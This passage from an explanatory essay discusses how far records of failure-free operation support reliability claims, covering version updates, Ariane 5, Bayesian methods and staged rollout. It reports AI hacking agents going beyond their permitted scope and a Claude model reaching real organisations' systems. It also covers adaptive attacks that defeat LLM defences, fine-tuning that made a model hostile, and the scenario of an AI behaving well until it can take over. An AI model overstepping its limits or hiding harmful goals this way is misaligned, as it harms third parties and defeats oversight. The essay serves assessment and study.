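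The conditions limit the conclusion even more than the numbers do. AISI had given the agents open access to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, to measure the most the models could do. In Zhao's terms, this was closer to the instructor's lesson than to the examination. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the permitted scope. Those mistakes can't be the whole explanation, since agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed.

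Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own hacking tests and found three incidents in which a Claude model got into a real organisation's systems. That is about 1 in 47,000, nearly 4,000 times lower than AISI's rate. But Anthropic's tests were supposed to have no internet connection, and the models could reach real systems only because of a configuration error. Most of the runs presumably gave the model no chance to attack anyone real, so they provide little evidence about what it would do if it had the chance. The right denominator for that claim is the number of runs in which the connection was open.

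The deployments most like AISI's runs are those in which other laboratories and security firms give the same models a hard hacking task, an open internet connection and no filters. For them, a rate of several per cent is a reasonable starting point. A company that gives an agent internet access and difficult but ordinary office work, with the filters on, shares only some of these conditions. It can't use the 8.2% as an estimate, but it has good reason to test what its agent does when a task turns out to be impossible. The support model answers questions about bills and can't reach the internet, so its manager can infer almost nothing from the 122 runs about the model's next conversation.

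## Whether earlier successes still count after a change

The company replaces version 1 of the support model with version 2, which has had 100 conversations so far, all without a serious failure. The manager now has a record of 3,100 such conversations, but 3,000 of them were with version 1.

Other things can change too. Aghazadeh Chakherlou (2024), in *A Contribution to Probabilistic Dependability Assessment*, lists changes to a system, to its environment and to the way people use it. Their effects are easiest to see in the formula f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + …, where each f is the share of use that falls in a slice and each p is the failure probability there:

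- A change in the system, such as retraining, alters the p's.
- A change in use, such as opening in Portugal, alters the f's.
- A change in the surroundings can alter either. If the company raises a tariff and nobody updates the model, a reply that was right last month is wrong today, although the question and the model are the same.

Some systems change without a new release. Zhao and colleagues point out that a self-driving car's failure rate can shift because its learned parts keep learning or because the car moves to different roads.

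Reweighting the log deals with a new mix of demands, but not with demands that the log doesn't contain.

### An old program in a new rocket

On 4 June 1996, Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. The software that failed had worked without trouble on an earlier rocket, Ariane 4. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss through these steps:

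1. Ariane 5 carried two units that measured its orientation and movement, one active and one as a backup. They ran identical software, almost unchanged from Ariane 4.
2. Part of that software aligned the instruments before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, so that engineers could quickly restart a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature, but kept it.
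3. The alignment software calculated a number that depended on the rocket's horizontal speed. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the number grew too large for the 16 bits reserved for it, which can hold values only up to 32,767.
4. The error made the backup unit shut down, as its specification required. The active unit shut down a fraction of a second later for the same reason.
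5. The active unit sent out a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened, and the rocket broke up.

The engineers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error. They protected four and left three unprotected because physical limits or a wide margin seemed to make protection unnecessary. On Ariane 4 the horizontal number was safe, because that rocket's trajectory couldn't push it past the limit. Successful Ariane 4 flights, however many there were, therefore provided no evidence about larger values.

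A ground test with simulated signals from the Ariane 5 trajectory would have exposed the fault. Nobody ran one, because the unit's specification didn't include that trajectory. Engineers did simulate whole flights, but they used a software imitation of the units instead of the real ones. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board presumed that the project had kept the old alignment feature because it seemed unwise to change software that worked well. That is often a good rule, but this software had worked well on flights with a different trajectory.

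### "Proven in use"

Engineers call a component "proven in use" when they justify a new use of it by its record in an earlier one. IEC 61508 and the car industry's standard ISO 26262 both allow such arguments. The conditions for software are strict. According to *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, the inputs must match, all failures must be detected, and the whole record must come from exactly the same version. Daniels and Tudor add that the hardware must be the same. They say the count starts again after any change unless somebody can justify keeping the earlier data, which is also how engineers treat stress tests on airframes.

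DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, relies on how developers wrote and checked the program and doesn't accept these statistical arguments. Ariane 5 would have failed the condition about inputs, no matter how many flights Ariane 4 had completed.

If the count restarts after every change, a service that changes often can never build up a long record. Suppose the support model has 1,000 conversations a month and the company updates it every month. No version gets more than 1,000 trials, so the 95% upper limit on its failure probability never falls below 0.3%, even after ten years without a failure. But if all earlier successes count, a company could replace the whole model and still credit the new one with the old one's successes.

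### Version 2 after 100 conversations

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, describe current practice as often all or nothing, and think both extremes are unsatisfactory. The manager could instead count each version 1 success as a fraction of a success, such as one tenth:

| How she counts the 3,000 earlier successes | Equivalent clean trials | 95% upper limit on the failure probability |
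|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 100 | about 3% |
| One tenth each | 400 | 0.75% |
| In full | 3,100 | 0.1% |

The 400 in the middle row is 100 + 3,000/10. Bayesian statisticians use the same kind of discount under the name "power prior".

The middle figure doesn't come with the usual 95% guarantee, and how far it can be trusted depends on the manager's reason for choosing one tenth. Suppose version 2's true failure rate is 1% of conversations. It would get through its first 100 without a failure 37% of the time, and each time the manager would report a limit of 0.75%, which is too low. A 95% procedure should make that mistake at most 5% of the time.

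The history of earlier updates could provide a reason to keep counting earlier successes. If the company has logs from ten past updates, the manager can check how well each version's error rate predicted the next one's. If there are too few serious failures for this, she could use minor mistakes, though serious ones may not follow the same pattern.

She could also look at how the supplier made the change. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote template safety arguments for autonomous systems with learned parts. Their template for changes requires evidence that the agreed changes are adequate and correctly implemented and deployed, and that the tools and procedures for making them are sound. A manager who can't find out what the supplier changed has little basis for giving the earlier successes any weight.

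Often the best use of the old log is to test the new version on the same questions. The manager can give version 2 the opening questions from the 3,000 conversations and compare its replies with version 1's. If 2,900 replies are identical and still correct under today's tariffs, reviewers need to judge only the other 100. This tests version 2 directly, so she doesn't have to guess how much version 1's successes on those questions should count. But it only tests opening replies, because the customers' later messages responded to version 1 and might have been different with version 2. If the model's wording is partly random, few replies will be identical, and reviewers will have many more to judge.

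### How a small update can spread

In an ordinary program, an engineer can sometimes show that a change to the address template can't affect how late fees are calculated, because the two parts share no code or data. Showing this is much harder with a learned system, because training adjusts numbers that many answers depend on.

A very simple learned program is enough to show the problem. Suppose it sends a conversation to a clerk when the conversation's weights add up to 1 or more. The weights are 0.7 for a disputed charge, 0.4 for Portuguese and 0.35 for a business tariff. The company decides that the support model can now handle disputes in Portuguese and retrains the program on examples of them, which lowers the weights for "disputed charge" and "Portuguese" by 0.1 each.

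| Conversation | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed charge in Portuguese | 1.10, goes to the clerk | 0.90, stays with the model |
| Disputed charge on a business tariff | 1.05, goes to the clerk | 0.95, stays with the model |

The company wanted the first result, but the second is an accident, because none of the new examples involved a business tariff. A large language model has billions of weights, and nobody can list in advance which answers an adjustment will affect.

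In a much stranger case, reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. Afterwards, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. GPT-4o is an old model and few companies would train on such examples, so the 20% is a poor guide to the effects of an ordinary update. But a supplier's assurance that an update "only affects code" isn't a good reason to carry over a record of success on billing tasks.

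Salako and Muhammad take a similar view of the monitor in a self-driving car. Further training, or a new threshold for raising the alarm, can change how often each type of failure occurs. They say their results apply only between significant updates, unless the calculation allows for such changes.

### Conservative results for evidence from before a change

A flat discount also leaves no room for doubt about the update once version 1 has a long enough record. If version 1 had had 30,000 clean conversations, counting each as one tenth would give version 2 a limit of about 0.1%, even though no number of conversations with version 1 can show whether the update broke something.

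Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor state separately her doubt about whether earlier successes still count. It uses the least favourable prior that fits what she claims to know. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) note that assessors have long judged new mechanical systems by the failure history of older ones, but that software makes this harder. In *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024) study an assessor who already has some confidence that the system is free of faults. According to Salako and Muhammad, the study shows that earlier operation can then support stronger claims when there is little data from after the change.

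Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider a self-driving car that stays the same while the season changes. It has driven in a city through autumn and winter without a failure, and its assessor wants to make a claim about spring and summer. One trial is one traffic scenario. The assessor makes these statements:

- She is 80% sure that the failure probability in winter is at most 1 in 10,000.
- She is equally sure of the same limit for summer.
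- She is 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter. Her reason is that difficult scenarios, such as those with rain or poor visibility, make up 9% of the total in summer and 14% in winter.

She wants to know how confident she can be that the failure probability in summer is at most 1 in 1,000. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report that 200 clean summer scenarios give her at least 84.4% confidence, and that adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises this to about 89.9%. They estimate that the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, so each winter scenario counts for roughly an eighth of a summer one. They also find that further winter scenarios add less and less, and her confidence levels off.

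The idea is good, but those figures don't seem to be worst cases. The three statements also allow this prior:

| Prior probability | Failure probability in winter | Failure probability in summer |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 100% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 0 | just above 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | just above 1 in 1,000 | the same as in winter |

With this prior, 200 clean summer scenarios give the assessor a confidence of only 82.7%, and adding the 1,000 winter ones raises it to 84.7%. But after 30,000 clean winter scenarios it would fall to 29%, because such a long run suggests a car that never fails in winter, and under this prior such a car is bad in summer. Nobody is likely to believe this about a real car, but the assessor hasn't said anything that rules it out. She could avoid the problem by defending one more statement, for example that a car which never fails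 in winter is at least as likely as any other to be good in summer.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work, but the same calculation works for them. Suppose the manager applies the three statements to versions 1 and 2 instead of winter and summer. After 100 clean conversations with version 2, she can be 81% confident that its failure probability is at most 1 in 1,000. Adding the 3,000 conversations with version 1 raises this to 84% with the prior in the table. If she were certain that both versions had the same failure probability, her confidence would be 98.5%. So a 10% doubt about whether the update made things worse removes most of the benefit of the version 1 record. Evidence that reduces this doubt, such as a replay of old questions, would help her far more than a longer version 1 record.

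### Widening use in stages

The company could give version 2 to a few customers first and add more as successes accumulate, rather than deciding once whether it is good enough for everybody. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, call this "confidence bootstrapping". Some initial confidence justifies limited use, and if that use goes well, the added confidence justifies expanding it.

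Their method gives the assessor a "confidence horizon", which is how much longer the system can operate before the chance of a mishap exceeds the level that the company or a regulator accepts. Their example is a claim that a fleet of cars has a 90% chance of getting through the next year without an accident caused by its self-driving functions. This is much easier to support than a claim about a very low accident rate per mile.

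Laplace's rule gives a rough idea of how the horizon grows. With a uniform prior, after n clean conversations the chance of at least one failure in the next m is m/(n + m + 1). If the manager accepts a 10% risk per stage and has 3,000 clean conversations with the same version, the next stage can have 333 conversations. If none of those fails, the one after can have 370. She would need 22 such stages to reach 30,000 conversations, and although each stage stays within her 10% limit, the chance of completing them all without a failure is only about 10%.

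The result is very different if she has good reason to think that the system may never fail. Suppose she gives this a probability of 90% and knows nothing about how often the system would fail otherwise. After 3,000 conversations without a failure, the chance of a failure in the next 3,000 is at most 2.6%, whatever the failure rate of a faulty system. The chance of any later failure is at most 10%, however long the company runs the system. Staged use therefore works best for systems that may be close to perfect, which a language model is unlikely to be.

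Bishop and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference instead of a uniform prior. They make a related comparison between two extremes, saying that confidence is much easier to build for a self-moving factory crane, which does a limited job in a protected place, than for a car that millions of people will take onto public roads.

The horizon also runs out sooner when the fleet grows. A horizon of 12,000 trips lasts a year if the fleet makes 1,000 trips a month. If the fleet starts at that rate but the company adds capacity for another 1,000 monthly trips each month, the horizon lasts less than five months.

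The method is weak at its first stage and whenever the system changes. The system has no operating record at the start, so the first customers or road users bear the risk that the assessor's prior is wrong. Companies also tend to improve a system between stages. The successes from the previous stage then belong to an earlier version, and the manager must again decide how much they count.

### Surroundings that respond to the system

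Attackers adapt to a learned system, unlike winter weather, which doesn't get harder because a car has learned to drive in it. Suppose one wording in 10,000 makes the support model waive a charge that the customer owes. If ordinary customers' wordings are like random draws, there is a 74% chance that none of 3,000 conversations contains such a wording. A fraudster with a program that tries random wordings has a 95% chance of finding one within 30,000 attempts. He can then use it every time and sell it to others.

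In the formula, the attacker moves the f's towards the slice with the highest p, so the failure rate among his conversations could reach 100%. The model's resistance to every known attack doesn't help much either, because attackers stop using methods that don't work.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, shows how misleading such a record can be. They examined 12 published defences for language models. The original papers on most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

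The manager needs to know how much effort it takes an attacker to find a failure. She could hire testers and count each tester's week of work as one trial. If the testers worked independently and had no success in thirty trials, that would support an upper limit of about 10% on the chance that an attacker succeeds in a week. The limit would apply only to attackers with skills and tools similar to the testers', and both are likely to improve.

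Honest customers also change their behaviour, and many will stop checking their bills after a year of correct balances. A wrong balance will then do more harm before anybody notices it. If the company relies on complaints to find failures, the system's record will look better than it should.

### When a failure would be catastrophic

The company may eventually let the model issue refunds. A clean record with refunds of up to £10 is weak evidence about refunds of up to £10,000, partly because few fraudsters will work hard for £10. But the company can raise the limit in steps, and it will survive a loss at any step. The dispute is more serious when one failure could be irreversible.

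Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes this argument about AI systems that would be able to kill everyone. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that developers can train and test a system only in conditions where they would survive its failures, and then have to hope that its good behaviour carries over to conditions where they wouldn't. He and Nate Soares returned to the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), writing that people can correct an AI that turns out badly only until it becomes able to defeat them, so their methods have to work the first time.

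There are thus no trials under dangerous conditions, and nobody can collect them by waiting, because there would be no chance to try again after the first failure. Trials under other conditions may still be useful. The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected in 2022 that Yudkowsky often conflates the need to succeed on the first critical try with the claim that people can't learn anything useful from earlier failures. Yudkowsky thinks earlier trials teach too little because the system itself would be different by the critical try. It would have abilities and options it never had in testing, and a system with harmful goals has a reason to behave well until it can achieve them. Every success so far also fits the rival generalisation that the system will behave well only until then.

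One reply is that people can approach the dangerous conditions gradually. Clara Collier argued in a 2025 review for the magazine *Asterisk* that the book's case depends on a sudden jump in ability. If progress is slower, researchers can study many intermediate systems and learn from their failures. Max Harms of MIRI answered in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that the argument doesn't need a jump, because even with small steps there will be a first system able to take over.

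Ariane 5 suggests that each of them is partly right. If engineers had flown a series of rockets, each slightly faster than the last, they would eventually have lost one just past the 16-bit limit, found the cause and fixed it. Small steps would have made the failure less damaging, but they would have given no warning before the limit, because the software worked perfectly up to 32,767. Gradual extension helps if failures begin while people can still recover from them. Yudkowsky fears that an AI capable of planning would avoid failing at that stage.

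The other reply is that the same mechanism may produce the behaviour in both conditions. Anyone who compared the variable's limit with Ariane 5's planned trajectory could have predicted the fault before the flight. For language models, Anthropic's *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) suggests that training selects and refines one of the many characters a model learns to imitate, and that this character's traits shape what the model does across tasks. If this mechanism is right, honesty about small refunds is some evidence of honesty about large ones. The results of Betley and colleagues fit this idea, because training on insecure code seems to have changed the model's character as well as its code. They also show how easily an update could change that character for the worse.

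Alignment researchers at Anthropic interpret the evidence differently. Jan Leike was hopeful in *Alignment is not solved but it increasingly looks solvable* (January 2026). His approach is gradual, with people aligning models that are good enough to help align the next ones. Evan Hubinger, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), agreed that current models are mostly well behaved. But he expected the hardest problems to come with systems too capable for people to check, and thought researchers hadn't encountered those problems yet.

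The shared-mechanism reply seems the stronger of the two, because it could give a reason to expect good behaviour in conditions that nobody can test. So far it rests on a hypothesis about character that researchers have tested only where failure would do little harm. They could strengthen it by using the hypothesis to predict, before they run an experiment, which updates will spoil a model's behaviour and at what stakes. If they predicted wrongly about £500 refunds, they would learn that the mechanism isn't what they thought, without causing much harm.
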